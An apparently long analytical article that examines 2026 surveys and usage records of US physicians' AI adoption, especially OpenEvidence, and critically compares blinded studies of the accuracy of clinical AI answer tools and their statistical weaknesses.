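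Even 39% was high for its time. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) reports on a survey of 1,267 primary care clinicians from September to November 2024, in which 32% used AI for clerical support and half of those, or 16% of the total, did so daily. Use was growing quickly, but a rise from 16% to 39% in little more than half a year would be remarkable. More likely, Elation's customers are unusually heavy users of AI.

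The compensation study from Doximity (2026) reports that 66% of physicians use AI daily or weekly. According to Becker's ASC Review's *52% of physicians still feel overworked*, the questions on AI and careers come from a separate survey in June 2026. The 66% therefore doesn't describe the nearly 23,000 physicians in the study who reported their pay in 2025. Doximity doesn't give the number who answered the June survey.

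| Sponsor | Who answered | Question | Percentage of whom | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | 1,692 US physicians, January–February 2026 | Which of 17 AI uses they have in their practice | The 1,342 who answered this question | 72% named a use, or 81% with "uncertain" |
| Wolters Kluwer | 203 US doctors from online panels, March 2026 | How often they use generative AI at work | All doctors | 52% daily |
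| Elation Health, reported by Pennic | 163 clinicians among its customers, September–October 2026 | How often they use AI | The 120 clinicians who use AI | 75% daily |
| Doximity | US physicians, June 2026, number not given | How often they use AI for clinical or administrative work | All physicians | 66% daily or weekly |

Figures from other countries are harder to use. Heidi, a company that sells an AI scribe, surveyed 1,823 clinicians in 25 countries in May 2026, an average of 73 per country (Heidi, *Clinicians Are Adopting AI to Solve the Documentation Crisis*). The headline result is that 83% adopted AI ahead of official policies (Pennic, 2026, *Heidi Health Releases Pressure Points 2026 Report on Global Clinical AI Adoption*). This figure combines two facts, that clinicians use AI and that they started before their employer had rules, so it can't be compared with any row of the table.

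### Sampling error and the people who didn't answer

None of these sponsors reports a random sample with a known response rate. News coverage often passes over this and treats a large number of respondents as sufficient. The usual formula for sampling error shows what a large number can do. For a share $p$ among $n$ randomly chosen people, the margin at the usual 95% level is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.81\times 0.19}{1342}}\approx 0.021.$$

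The AMA's 81% has a margin of error of about 2 points either way. If the AMA repeated the survey many times with new random samples of the same size, about 95% of the results would fall within 2 points of the true value. Wolters Kluwer's 52%, from 203 doctors, has a margin of about 7 points. That gives a range of 45% to 59%, so the survey can't establish that a majority of doctors used AI daily in March 2026. Elation's 75%, from 120 clinicians, has a margin of about 8 points.

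The margin of error formula uses only the share and the number of answers. It doesn't account for people who declined or for how respondents were selected, so the same share among 1,342 visitors to an AI conference would also give a margin of 2 points.

The AMA's data give some idea of how much larger the other errors can be. Of its 1,692 participants, 350 did not answer the question on uses. Most had probably quit the survey by then, since the number of answers falls from 1,692 for an opinion question near the beginning to 1,163 for a question on skill loss. The share of all participants with a named use was 57% if none of the 350 used AI and 78% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is 21 points wide even without accounting for physicians who did not take part.

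Physicians who ignored the invitation are a bigger problem, because nobody knows how many there were. Suppose again that users of AI were one and a half times as likely to respond as non-users. Then a result of 72% would mean a true share of 63%, a difference of 9 points. (The match with Doximity's 63%, which has the same weakness, is a coincidence.)

The mix of respondents also affects the total, even if every group answers accurately. Today's Hospitalist's *How physicians think AI will boost productivity, compensation* gives Doximity's figures for weekly AI use by age: 73% of physicians in their thirties, 66% in their forties, 59% in their fifties and 52% in their sixties. A sample divided equally among the four groups would produce a total of about 63%, while one divided equally between the two youngest would produce about 70%. Specialty has a similar effect, with 66% of primary care physicians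 using AI compared with 58% of surgeons. Weighting can correct for age and specialty, which are on record for nearly every physician, but not for enthusiasm for AI.

### Which differences are real

Three surveys between November 2025 and March 2026 can be compared on how many physicians used AI at all. The figure was 63% in Doximity's winter wave, 72% for the uses named in the AMA's survey, and 88% in Wolters Kluwer's survey, counting every answer from "a few times per year" upwards. Adoption was rising, but it is unlikely to have risen by 25 points in a few months. The order of the results fits the wording of the questions. Doximity counted physicians who said they were using AI in their practice. The AMA listed specific uses, including some, such as translation, that physicians might not have thought of as AI. Wolters Kluwer's scale included physicians who used AI only a few times a year,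 even for minor tasks such as rewording emails.

The surveys agree much better about frequent use. Daily use among all physicians was 47% in Doximity's winter wave (calculated by multiplication) and 52% in Wolters Kluwer's March survey, a difference within the latter's 7-point margin of error. This makes sense, because people who use AI every day don't need a list to remind them and will give the same answer however the question is phrased. Two companies with different samples therefore estimated that about half of US physicians used AI daily in early 2026, though both figures may be too high if physicians keen on AI were more likely to respond.

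Calculated with the same denominator as the other figures, Elation's 75% becomes at least 55%, which is no longer an outlier. In Doximity's pooled data, 51% of family physicians already used AI daily, and Elation's figure is for primary care clinicians half a year later. The 66% in Doximity's compensation study is higher than 52% mainly because it includes people who use AI once a week. Wolters Kluwer's figure for weekly use is 74%, and chance alone could produce a gap close to those 8 points if Doximity's sample was in the hundreds.

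The growth within each series is real. The AMA's measure of named uses rose by 34 points, too much to be explained by sampling error or a modest shift in who responded. The speed of growth is less certain, because Wolters Kluwer's 2026 panel could have been unusually keen on AI, or its 2025 panel unusually reluctant to use it. Either could explain part of the 34-point drop in a year in its share of doctors who never use generative AI at work. The AMA's "no use" share fell by 15 points in about 14 months.

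Wolters Kluwer's survey doesn't settle whether AI use surged in 2026, as Vaidya reported. In March, 52% were using AI daily, give or take 7 points, so "more than half" in November is compatible with either strong growth or almost none.

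## What clinicians ask: 271 million questions to OpenEvidence

OpenEvidence's servers record every question, so the company can measure how often physicians use its answer tool without surveying them. Patel, Finlayson, Jena and colleagues (2026) analyzed these records in *Clinician Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Clinical Information Platform*, published in the medical journal JAMA on 15 October 2026. The records cover 952,008 verified US clinicians, who sent the platform about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026.

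According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), 556,200 of these clinicians were physicians. The others included pharmacists, as well as nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who examine and treat patients after a shorter training than physicians. "Verified" refers to the sign-up process, in which new users have to give the identification number that the federal government issues to licensed providers, according to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026).

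Records avoid the two main weaknesses of the surveys because they don't rely on memory and they include clinicians who would have ignored a questionnaire. They also capture use that employers don't know about. In 2025, executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned from OpenEvidence's leaders that a third of the system's 9,000 doctors were regular users, according to *Have a thorny medical question?*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Miami Herald. But the records cover only one product, and they contain the question and its answer but not what the clinician did next, if anything.

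### From 355 monthly users to 703,265

The number of clinicians using OpenEvidence in a given month rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The final count is more informative than the nearly 2,000-fold increase, because almost any successful product grows by a large multiple when it starts with so few users. Jena told Harvard Medical School that the adoption of electronic health records, by contrast, was slow and "only really occurred after government regulation".

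OpenEvidence is free, and doctors sign up directly, without going through a hospital's purchasing department (MedCity News, 2026). "We treated physicians like consumers," its founder, Daniel Nadler, told the New York Times. Hospitals, by contrast, had to buy electronic records and train their staff to use them.

Each active user also asked more questions, up from 18.0 a month at the start of the period to 39.5 at the end (Yesil, 2026, *950,000 Clinicians Rely on AI for Treatment Decisions*). Multiplying users by questions gives about 28 million questions in June 2026, a tenth of the total for all 30 months. The company told the New York Times that its volume had nearly doubled in the half-year to May. If volume grew at that pace from January to June, nearly half of the 271 million questions came in those six months, so the study mostly describes recent behaviour.

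About 90% of users came back from one month to the next. Jeannot (2026), who writes for Swiss physicians in *OpenEvidence : qui l'utilise*, concludes from the growth and this return rate that the platform has become a daily working tool. The return rate can't establish daily use, because a physician who asks one question a month also counts as returning. It also doesn't prove that the habit lasts. If every active user had a 90% chance of returning each month, only about 28% would return every month for a year ($0.9^{12}\approx 0.28$), though some of the others would come back later.

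### The average clinician

Dividing all the questions by all the clinicians gives

$$\frac{271{,}000{,}000}{952{,}008}\approx 285$$

questions each, or 9.5 a month over 30 months. This seems to clash with the 39.5 questions a month at the end of the period. The difference is that the 9.5 includes every month before a clinician joined and every month in which they asked nothing.

Physicians asked 172.1 million questions, or about 309 each, according to Gesund.at's *KI im Praxisalltag* (2026). In months when they used the platform, they asked an average of 37.1. Dividing 309 by 37.1 gives 8.3, so the average physician in the study was active in only about eight of the 30 months, probably because most had joined late.

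An average of 285 also doesn't show the difference between heavy and light users. In a hypothetical group of ten clinicians, one might ask ten questions on each of 250 working days, while the other nine ask 39 each over the whole period. The group would average 285 questions per clinician, but nobody would be close to that number, and one person would have asked 88% of the questions. The median, the number for the clinician in the middle of the ranking, would be 39, which is a much better guide to the typical user.

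Nurse practitioners and physician assistants asked 44.5 questions per active month, compared with 37.1 for physicians. Clinicians other than physicians asked more than a third of all questions, and surveys limited to physicians exclude these clinicians.

### What the records can confirm about daily use

Active physicians ask an average of 37.1 questions a month, or nearly two per working day, but that average doesn't show that most of them use OpenEvidence daily. It would be about the same if a fifth of them asked 130 questions a month and the rest asked 14. Most would then use OpenEvidence on at most 14 days a month, and probably fewer, since questions tend to come in bunches.

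Monthly numbers set an upper limit on daily use, because anyone who uses the platform daily also uses it monthly. Physicians made up 58% of all users. If they made up the same share of June's active users, about 410,000 physicians used OpenEvidence that month, or roughly 40% of the little over a million physicians in the US. Their share of active users may have been higher, but even at two-thirds, fewer than half of US physicians used the platform that month. The number who used it daily must have been smaller, possibly much smaller.

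Claims about the platform's reach often go further than this. Examples appear in *MMS Corporate Supporter*, a Massachusetts Medical Society page about OpenEvidence as a sponsor; *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish article based partly on the Financial Times; and *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author, Jena, with the JAMA study.

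| Claim | Where it appears | Estimate from the records |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of US physicians use it daily, "on average" | Massachusetts Medical Society | About 40% used it at all in June 2026 |
| More than half of US physicians are regular users | Miami Herald | About 40% used it at all in June 2026 |
| Nearly two-thirds of US physicians use it | Stenlund | Just over half had used it at least once by June 2026 |
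| Physicians ask more than a million questions a day | Feng and colleagues | About 0.9 million a day from all clinicians, and perhaps 0.6 million from physicians |

The two-thirds claim dates from October and could have become true by then if about 100,000 more physicians joined over the summer. The words "on average" may explain the claim about daily use. Active users averaged 39.5 questions in a 30-day month, and more than one question a day is easily mistaken for use every day.

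The OpenEvidence records neither contradict nor confirm Doximity's finding that more than half of physicians use AI daily, because Doximity counted any AI tool, including scribes and ChatGPT. They are more useful for checking the survey results on literature search. In the winter of 2025–26, Doximity found that 35% of physicians searched the literature with AI, and the AMA found that 39% used AI for research summaries. OpenEvidence alone reached about 40% of all physicians a few months later, after growing rapidly. So even if physicians keen on AI were more likely to answer the surveys, they probably didn't inflate those percentages by much.

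### Treatment more than diagnosis

The researchers used a language model to sort the questions by clinical purpose and topic. Gesund.at reports that the results are based on 38.8 million classified questions, about one in seven of the 271 million. Clinical decisions accounted for 51.9% of physicians' questions. Treatment and management made up 33.1%, information about drugs 14.1%, and diagnosis 13.9%.

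With so many questions, sampling error is negligible, and the results depend on whether the model categorized each question correctly. The standard way to check is to have physicians label a sample by hand, without seeing the model's labels, and count how often the two sets match. Yesil's summary lists the automated classification as a limitation but gives no rate of agreement.

The model would have to make many errors for the main result to be wrong. Treatment and diagnosis together make up 47% of the questions. If the two were really equally common, at 23.5% each, the model would have had to classify about four in ten diagnosis questions as treatment and make no mistakes in the other direction. A current language model is unlikely to do that badly. Smaller errors are likely, because many questions belong in both categories. For example, if a patient on lithium, a psychiatric drug, has become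 confused, a physician who asks what to do needs to know both what is wrong and how to treat it.

Feng and colleagues drew 3,600 OpenEvidence questions from 36 specialties to test AI answers, and physicians rated answers to 620 of them. A language model grouped the questions by similarity into eleven themes. The largest was "Therapeutics and Toxicity", followed by "Evaluation and Management" and then "Diagnosis and Prognosis". Treatment also ranked ahead of diagnosis with this different method, but this is only a partial check because a language model sorted the questions both times.

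The 51.9% is less certain because it depends on what counts as a clinical decision. In May 2026, Jena put the share at about 60% while working through 90 million of the questions, according to Boing Boing. Some of the uncertainty probably comes from drug information. Treatment, drug information and diagnosis add up to 61.1%, so they can't all be part of the 51.9% unless the categories overlap. Drug information is the most likely to have been left out. But a physician who looks up the dose of apixaban for a man with failing kidneys is making a decision about his care. Counting all drug questions as decisions would raise the share to 66%.

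Whichever figure is right, physicians use OpenEvidence for clinical decisions on a large scale. Doximity's November findings were vaguest about this kind of use. The AMA's survey results are also consistent with it. In that survey, 17% of physicians used AI for help with diagnosis, less than half the share who used it for research summaries. But a physician who asks OpenEvidence about a treatment would probably tick "research summaries", so that category may include a good deal of decision-making.

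Treatment understandably comes first. A patient is diagnosed with diabetes once but needs treatment for decades, with a new decision whenever a drug stops working, causes side effects or interacts badly with another drug. Treatments also change faster than diseases do. Physicians can often settle a diagnosis with an examination or a blood test, which OpenEvidence can't perform.

Physicians mostly ask about choosing a treatment or a dose, but press coverage gives the impression that they ask mainly about diagnosis. The New York Times article opens with two medical students and a resident trying to diagnose an emergency patient's puzzling symptoms with OpenEvidence. Jeannot points out a similar bias in research, where most published evaluations of medical AI test diagnosis or licensing-examination questions. There is much less research on how reliable the tools are for choosing a treatment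 or a dose.

The shares may be different on other platforms. A physician with a diagnostic puzzle may prefer to talk it through with ChatGPT and save OpenEvidence for questions that need a citation. *Public Interest in an AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Tool* found that OpenEvidence drew 98.7% of web searches for the three AI clinical reference tools it compared, but the other two were DynaMed AI and ClinicalKey AI, so the comparison did not include ChatGPT or UpToDate.

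### Questions outside the physician's specialty

Many of the questions were outside the physician's own specialty, ranging from 35% of oncologists' questions to 88% of emergency physicians'. Jena called this one of the study's two main findings and said that physicians often use AI "in areas where they don't have specific expertise".

The 88% figure for emergency physicians overstates how often they ask about things outside their expertise. They treat heart attacks, strokes, overdoses and broken hips, so nearly every question they ask could be filed under cardiology, neurology or some other specialty. A question about a heart attack is well within their expertise. The 35% for oncologists is lower but probably more meaningful, because an oncologist who asks about heart rhythm or diabetes is asking about something outside their field.

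Wrong answers to such questions are the hardest to notice. For example, an oncologist whose lymphoma patient also has atrial fibrillation might ask which anticoagulant to prescribe. The oncologist might not think to mention a mechanical heart valve, as a cardiologist would, and might not see anything wrong with the reply. Jeannot argues that this raises the risk of automation bias.

But physicians look things up because they don't know them, and one who consulted AI only within their own specialty would gain little from it. As Nonalgorithmic observes, questions outside a physician's specialty are also the ones on which a consultation helps most. Whether asking AI these questions is dangerous depends partly on the alternative. If an oncologist would otherwise have called a cardiologist, the patient may be worse off with the AI answer. The patient may well be better off if the oncologist would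 otherwise have guessed, or if the wait for an appointment was three months. In a small town, the nearest human consultant may be hours away. Ben Long, a doctor in Corinth, Mississippi, told the New York Times that he has come to treat the app as "a consultant, a thought partner".

The records don't show what clinicians would have used instead of the AI answer. According to Jeannot, *Engaging With Medical Evidence in the Age of AI* (Khera, Bibbins-Domingo and Ross, 2026), an editorial in the same issue of JAMA, warns that a citation guarantees neither a correct reading of the source nor its relevance to the patient. Relevance is harder for clinicians to judge outside their own field.

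### Recent graduates and the use ratio

The researchers compared groups of physicians with a use ratio:

$$\text{use ratio}=\frac{\text{the group's share of platform use}}{\text{the group's share of the workforce}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that a group uses the platform as much as its size would predict. Physicians within ten years of graduation had the highest ratio of any career stage, 2.54. If, for example, they made up 20% of all physicians, they would account for about 51% of physicians' use (2.54 × 20%), and the other 80% would account for the remaining 49%. Each recent graduate would then use the platform about four times as much as other physicians, on average. This gap is wider than 2.54 because the ratio compares recent graduates with the average for all physicians, which their own use raises.

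Doximity's March report found a much smaller difference between age groups, but its figures by age counted a physician who asks one question a week the same as one who asks twenty a day. Gesund.at describes the ratio as a comparison of questions asked, which gives more weight to physicians who ask more often. Older physicians may also use other AI tools, such as scribes.

The ratios for specialties vary even more. Oncology and hematology had 2.00, internal medicine 1.88 and family medicine 1.80, while radiology and orthopedics had 0.24 and ophthalmology 0.23. Per head, oncologists and hematologists used OpenEvidence almost nine times as much as ophthalmologists. The gap between primary care physicians and surgeons was much smaller in Doximity's data on weekly use of any AI, at 66% and 58%. A surgeon who dictates notes to an AI scribe may have far fewer questions for a tool that searches the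 literature than a physician who spends the day choosing between drugs.

Residents and subspecialty fellows had a ratio of 1.84, well above average but lower than the ratio for recent graduates, perhaps because trainees, unlike newly independent physicians, have a supervisor to ask. Patel and colleagues suggest that early-career physicians are more comfortable with digital tools and may also be learning differently, using AI to supplement or replace reference works and literature searches.

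In their editorial, Khera and colleagues also raise a concern about this group. They ask whether ready-made summaries reinforce young physicians' learning or let them skip the effort that builds clinical reasoning, and they call for closer study of heavy use during training. The physicians in Doximity's November survey had the same worry. The records show that young physicians are among the tool's heavy users, but a count of questions can't show what anyone learned from the answers.

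### The company behind the records

Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. The company owns the records, so outside researchers could hardly have done the study without it, and federal money helped pay for the work. A count of users is also harder to slant than an opinion survey. But the counts depend on how active users and questions about clinical decisions are defined, and the company benefits from large numbers for both.

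JAMA is also tied to OpenEvidence through a multi-year agreement that lets the platform use the full text of 13 JAMA Network journals in its answers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *JAMA signs multi-year deal with OpenEvidence to inform AI-powered medical search engine*. The journal therefore published a study on the popularity of a platform that licenses its content. The AMA publishes the network's journals, so it has a commercial interest in an answer tool, and its own survey is a little less independent than it first appears. However, JAMA published the editorial's warnings alongside the study, and there is no sign that the agreement influenced the results.

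OpenEvidence and Doximity are direct rivals. They had sued each other, with claims of corporate espionage, and settled in October 2026 (Hughes 2026, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). Within a month, a study based on OpenEvidence's records and a survey by Doximity both showed that physicians use AI a great deal.

Nadler founded OpenEvidence in 2022. A funding round in September 2026 valued it at $15 billion, up from $3.5 billion in July 2025. It withdrew from the European Union and the UK in 2026, so its growth depends heavily on US clinicians. Stenlund reports that advertising, its main source of revenue, should bring in $400–500 million in 2026. Drug and device makers pay for short video ads matched to what doctors search for, according to eWeek's *‘ChatGPT for Doctors’ Startup OpenEvidence Secures $12B Valuation* (2026). The ads run during the roughly five seconds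 a physician waits for an answer. The company told the New York Times that physicians see them on 5% of their questions.

The company's revenue of $450 million a year is $37.5 million a month. It reports more than 42 million questions in one month of 2026, so it earns about 90 cents per question. If only 5% of questions come with an ad, each of those brings in about $18. The inputs come from different months, so the true figure could easily be half or double that, but even half would be a high price for a few seconds of one person's attention.

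The mix of questions helps to explain the price. Nearly half of physicians' questions are about treatment or drugs, and the specialty with the highest use ratio, oncology and hematology, prescribes some of the most expensive drugs in medicine. Advertisers can reach physicians as they choose what to prescribe, and an ad could affect that choice without changing the answer. To find out whether ads do, researchers would need data on prescriptions as well as questions.

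## A blind test of the tools' answers

Physicians worry most about accuracy, but surveys and usage records can't measure it. To measure it, researchers have to put questions to the tools and judge the answers, ideally without knowing which tool wrote each one. Three groups published large comparisons of this kind in June and July 2026. General-purpose models beat the clinical answer tools in the first and lost to them in the other two.

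### The Nature Medicine study

On 12 June 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system. They compared OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI with three general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The test had three parts, described in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026) and *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026).

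| What it tested | Questions | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a public set in the style of licensing examinations | Fixed correct answers |
| Agreement with clinicians | 500 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's public set of health conversations | A panel of three AI models |
| Real use | 100 questions that NYU physicians had asked their hospital's internal version of GPT | Twelve physicians, three for each answer, who didn't know which system had written it |

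The general-purpose models beat both clinical tools in all three parts. On the real questions, OpenEvidence only tied with Google's AI-generated search results, which the team included as an extra comparison.

The 100 real questions are the best evidence in the study. Oermann's team added them after the journal's reviewers objected that the other two parts relied on public questions. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that the questions covered diagnosis, treatment, medications, guidelines and clinical workflows. The physicians graded each answer on correctness, completeness, clarity and avoidance of harm. But 100 questions is a small sample. If a tool answered 80 correctly, the margin of error would be about 8 points either way. The test can therefore reveal a large gap between two tools, but it can't reliably rank tools with similar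 scores.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 already had successors when the study appeared, and all three companies have released newer models since. OpenEvidence also changes, but it has no public version numbers, so nobody can say exactly which version the team tested.

### Why the general-purpose models came out ahead

OpenEvidence blames the public questions. MedQA and HealthBench are on the internet with their answers or grading criteria, so a model may have seen them in training, and a high score may partly reflect memory. Daniel Nadler, OpenEvidence's founder, told Palmer that his company chose not to train on such material. The objection is fair for the first two parts, but it doesn't apply to the 100 real questions, which had never been public.

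Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of the Wolters Kluwer division that owns UpToDate, criticized the use of language models to grade HealthBench answers, saying they "tend to reward family resemblance". There is good evidence for such bias. When Feng and colleagues had three general-purpose models grade medical answers, GPT-5.5 rated its own answers much more highly than physicians did. But this bias can't explain the result on the real questions, because physicians graded those.

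Style may partly explain why physicians' overall rankings favor general-purpose models. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in the study, told Spichak that these models rank higher because they are more fluent and conversational. Clarity was one of the four criteria, and a fluent answer may also seem more correct than it is.

Oermann's explanation is that retrieval can fetch the wrong references. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that older models' answers were slightly less factual with retrieval than without it. A good general-purpose model may answer better from its training alone than when it is also given an irrelevant guideline.

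Some coverage explained the result by model size. A report on the German news site heise (Dennstädt, in *Medicine*) calls the losers "specialized small language models" in its headline. Ghassemi also says that large general models often outperform smaller specialized ones. Size is a less convincing explanation for clinical answer tools, which may run on large models themselves. Doximity's *Physician Ratings of Clinical AI Tools* (2026) attributes the similarity of the tools' answers to their "reliance on comparable foundational language models".

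The source of the real questions may also have affected the results. Physicians had typed all 100 into a version of GPT, and people tend to choose the tool they expect to answer a question well. Adam Rodman, a physician and AI researcher, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and a general-purpose model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If NYU's physicians do the same, the test used the kind of questions that GPT answers well.

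OpenEvidence also demanded a retraction and a public apology, and alleged that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest. It said that NYU had asked for access to OpenEvidence to power its own AI tool, that OpenEvidence had refused, and that the paper then "coincidentally appeared". The journal received the paper on 1 December 2025, more than six months before publication, so the team didn't write it in a hurry, but we can't tell from that date alone whether the refusal came first. Oermann stands by the results and says that the authors disclosed their interests as the journal requires.

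UpToDate's owner objected that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce the test, and that it lacked a rigorous standard for a right answer. The team had published its grading criteria but only some of the 100 questions. Without the full set, outsiders can't check whether the physicians' grades were right.

### A second test, with OpenEvidence's own questions

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence contacted another group of researchers, Feng and colleagues, about a new comparison, Palmer reports. They published their results less than two weeks later. OpenEvidence supplied the questions, emailed the survey and paid the physicians who completed it. None of the researchers works for the company. They fixed their analysis in advance, and Feng ran it without knowing which system was which.

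The survey showed each physician a question from their own specialty with two answers side by side. The answers came from two of four systems, chosen at random: OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The physicians marked which answer was better, and by how much, on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of verification and completeness. In total, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons on the 620 questions from OpenEvidence. The main score was the win difference:

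$$\text{win difference}=\frac{\text{wins}-\text{losses}}{\text{comparisons}}$$

A system that physicians always preferred would score 100%, and one with equal wins and losses would score 0%. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored 25%, Claude and Gemini about −2% each, and GPT-5.5 −21%. OpenEvidence also came first on the other four measures.

These margins are smaller than they sound, because ties were common. Physicians rated OpenEvidence's answer as more accurate than Claude's in 38% of comparisons, and saw no difference or preferred Claude's in the rest. When Feng and colleagues counted only cases where one answer was "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy score fell from 25% to 10%, though OpenEvidence still came first.

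About half of the physicians had OpenEvidence accounts and might have recognized and favored its style, but those without accounts also preferred its answers on accuracy, by 23% compared with 34% among account holders. A bigger worry is that only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians OpenEvidence emailed completed the survey.

The choice of questions can't fully explain why this test contradicts the NYU study. Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, the set on which OpenEvidence lost at NYU, and OpenEvidence won on those too, with an accuracy score of 14%. Palmer reports Oermann's suggestion that question length may also explain the difference, since NYU's physicians asked short questions and those in the OpenEvidence set were far longer. But each of the 20 randomly chosen examples that Feng and colleagues published is a single sentence, such as "What size distinguishes a pulmonary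 nodule from a pulmonary mass?"

The studies also differed in how they submitted questions, which has had less attention. Oermann's team typed every question into the clinical tools by hand because the companies hadn't given it an application programming interface (API), which lets researchers' software send questions automatically. Feng and colleagues had one for OpenEvidence. The two methods may not produce equally good answers. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tried both on clinical products in *First, do NOHARM*, and the products scored worse by hand in every comparison they could make. They ran the manual tests about a month earlier, so product updates could explain the gap. If the method caused the gap, though, the NYU result is closer to what a physician gets from the website.

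### Why the preferred answer may be wrong

A preference test shows which of two answers physicians like better, but finding out whether an answer is correct requires comparing it with the right answer. Suppose a physician types the question about the 76-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and forgets to mention his mechanical heart valve. Two tools both recommend apixaban, and one adds a neat table and ten references. Physicians will prefer the answer with the table, but both answers are wrong because this patient needs warfarin. Rating them against each other would not reveal the error.

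Experts' preferences are still evidence of accuracy, since a cardiologist will usually notice a bad answer about the heart. But several details in Feng and colleagues' data suggest that the physicians were partly rating something other than accuracy.

Answer length strongly affected the scores. Claude's accuracy score was 7% when its answer was the longer of the two and −21% when it was the shorter. A longer answer has room for more useful detail but also for more mistakes, so there is no obvious reason it should be more accurate. GPT-5.5 wrote the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, which probably accounts for much of its poor result.

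Seeing citations also raised OpenEvidence's accuracy score. The score was 25% among the two-thirds of physicians assigned to see only the text and 36% among the rest, who also saw the references, although a list of references doesn't change whether the text is true. Some physicians may have opened the references and found that they supported the answer. Most can't have opened many, because the median comparison took 127 seconds, in which a physician had to read two long answers and rate them on five scales.

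The physicians also disagreed with each other a good deal. Feng and colleagues report agreement of 74–77%, but they count two ratings as agreeing if they are within one step of each other on a five-step scale. Weighted kappa, a stricter statistic, is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It was between 0.23 and 0.38 for four of the measures and 0.09 for ease of verification. Feng and colleagues call most of these values moderate to high, but by the usual conventions they are only fair.

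Companies tend to win the preference tests they run. At the end of 2025, Doximity collected 1,315 comparisons from physicians who had put their own questions to its assistant, then called DoxGPT, and to a competitor. When physicians expressed a preference, they favored DoxGPT more than twice as often as the alternatives. But in 67% of the evaluations, they rated the better answer as nearly the same as the other or only a bit better. They also knew which product each answer came from, because they had typed the questions into each one themselves.

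### Severe errors in cases sent to specialists

Wu and colleagues, a group led from Stanford and Harvard, came closest to measuring whether the tools' answers are correct. They first published their study in December 2025. The July 2026 version added automated tests of four clinical answer tools, from OpenEvidence, Doximity, AMBOSS and Glass Health, but not of UpToDate Expert AI.

The researchers built 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from written questions that primary care physicians at Stanford had sent to specialists. They made ten variants of each case by changing details that shouldn't affect the advice, then compiled 4,249 actions a physician might take in response, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 (severely harmful to do) to 9 (severely harmful to leave out). An error counted as severe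 only if all three raters agreed that it was.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer immunotherapy, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised withholding the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested giving it more slowly, with drugs to dampen the reaction. Both answers are fluent, and a physician outside the field could easily accept either.

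According to Palmer, the clinical answer tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, and the general-purpose models in 8.9% to 24.6%. A language model matched the answers to the experts' ratings, but it agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Several of the researchers consult for or hold visiting posts at Google or Meta, which make general-purpose models, so the clinical tools' lower error rates went against the researchers' outside interests.

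More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, in which the tool left out something important, such as a test or a warning. This makes the percentages hard to apply to everyday use. The grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. A physician who asks a quick question doesn't expect a full plan, and would order many of the missing tests anyway. But an omission is harder to notice than a false statement, because there is nothing on the screen to check.

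The emphasis on omissions helps explain why the clinical tools did so well. General-purpose models improved when Wu and colleagues instructed them to be complete, but they still did not catch up with the clinical tools. The same instruction made the clinical tools worse, probably because their makers had already built in better instructions.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the physician did nothing, there would be a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than from following any of the models. The 22% that Doximity's chief executive quoted to investors probably came from an earlier version of this study. Such a figure describes the worst model in the comparison, and most of the harm would come from advice the model left out.

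### How physicians "chose" OpenEvidence

Three companies each announced that they had ranked first in this study. Doximity claimed first place on the study's "real-world clinical sample", and AMBOSS's *Independent benchmark* (2026) claimed first place over the other three clinical tools. In the automated tests, the differences among the four tools were small enough to be due to chance.

OpenEvidence (2026) advised taking the study's benchmark results "with a grain of salt" and promoted a different finding, that physicians chose its tool more than every other external AI chatbot combined. That finding comes from a trial within the study in which 101 physicians each worked through six cases. In two of the cases, they could use any resource. They used OpenEvidence in 22.3% of those responses and other external AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in 19.8%.

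There were 202 such responses, so the percentages correspond to 45 and 40. OpenEvidence led all the others combined by five responses, and since each physician contributed two, three physicians with different habits could have reversed the lead.

The word "external" also does not cover the GPT-5.4 assistant that the researchers built into the trial. Seventy-two physicians used it in 222 cases. Each had only two cases in the part of the trial designed around the assistant, which accounts for at most 144. Unless physicians broke the rule against AI in the part reserved for conventional resources, the other 78 or more were cases where they could use anything. They therefore used the built-in assistant far more often than OpenEvidence, no doubt partly because it was already on the screen.

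None of this measures the quality of answers, because the physicians chose a tool before they saw its answer and never compared OpenEvidence's answer with another tool's. Nadler calls physicians' daily choices the most important benchmark in clinical AI, arguing that they quickly abandon a tool that fails them. But they can abandon it only for failures they notice. Price and habit also affect the choice, and OpenEvidence is free.

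### Doximity's test of medication doses

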